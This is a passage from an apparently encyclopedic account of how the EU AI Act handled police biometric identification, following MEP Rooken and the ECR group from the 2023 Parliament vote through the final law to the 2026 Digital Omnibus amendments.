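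On 14 June 2023 Parliament rejected the EPP's exceptions and adopted its negotiating position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. In the ECR Group's *Parliament position on AI Act a great starting point for negotiations*, Rooken said he hoped the Council would share Parliament's concern about "real-time" systems. He still opposed any facial recognition in public spaces, but did not mention recordings this time. Złotowski called the text a good starting point for further amendments, especially to strengthen innovation.

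The minutes, published as the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), give the outcome but not the individual votes, so they do not show how Rooken voted on the EPP's exceptions or on the text as a whole. His speech the day before does not establish how he voted either.

### What became law

The Council wanted exceptions for the police, and Parliament gave up its complete ban during the negotiations. By late 2023 Parliament was seriously considering allowing limited live identification in return for concessions elsewhere, according to Biometric Update's *EU considers some remote biometric identification in a trade-off for prohibitions*. The two sides reached a deal on 8 December, after a final round of more than 37 hours. The LIBE and IMCO committees approved it in February 2024 by 71 votes to 8, with 7 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs approve Interinstitutional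 Agreement on Artificial Intelligence Act*.

Parliament passed the law on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. Rooken had left JA21 by then but still sat with the ECR. His committee vote in May 2023 is weak evidence of how he voted on the final law, because that law contained the kind of exceptions he had asked Parliament to refuse.

The law lets police use live identification to search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may also use it to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, and to find suspects in listed offences with a maximum sentence of at least four years. A court or an independent authority must approve each use in advance. In an emergency the police can start first, but they must request approval within 24 hours. These uses are allowed only where national law permits them, so member states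 kept the choice Rooken had wanted to remove.

The rules on recordings are looser. Police searching for a suspect or a convicted person need approval from a judge or an administrative authority, and must request it within 48 hours of starting. They do not need approval for the first identification of a possible suspect based on facts directly linked to the crime. The law forbids untargeted searches with no connection to an offence or a missing person.

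The law contains provisions similar to some of Rooken's other proposals, though they are usually weaker. Public bodies and some companies must assess the effect of high-risk systems on fundamental rights. People can complain to the authorities and ask for an explanation of certain decisions. The law bans emotion recognition only in workplaces and education, except for medical and safety reasons.

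### The amendments of 2026

The EU has since begun to revise the Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus on AI. On 18 March 2026, LIBE and IMCO voted by 101 to 9, with 8 abstentions, to delay the rules on high-risk systems and to ban "nudification" tools, which produce fake nude images of real people. Agence Europe's *Report on revision of Artificial Intelligence Act largely adopted* covers the vote. The full Parliament adopted its amendments eight days later (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026) and approved a compromise text on 16 June (Council of the EU, 2026).

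The delay postpones the safeguards for biometric identification in recordings, because they are among the rules on high-risk systems. It does not affect the ban on live use, which has applied since February 2025.

The ECR supported the revision in committee but wanted it to go further. By then Rooken had been out of Parliament for more than a year and a half, and the group had new negotiators. In *ECR backs AI Omnibus but warns*, the group's IMCO shadow rapporteur, Piotr Müller, called for the removal of obligations that companies could not meet in practice, for realistic deadlines and for more room for research. He objected to a system that put "control over creativity" and regretted that the committees had rejected an ECR amendment requiring the Commission to keep clear records of its exchanges with major AI providers.

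Assita Kanko, the group's coordinator in LIBE, said that Europe had to balance fundamental rights against innovation and risked falling behind if its rules became too complex. Neither she nor Müller mentioned biometric identification.
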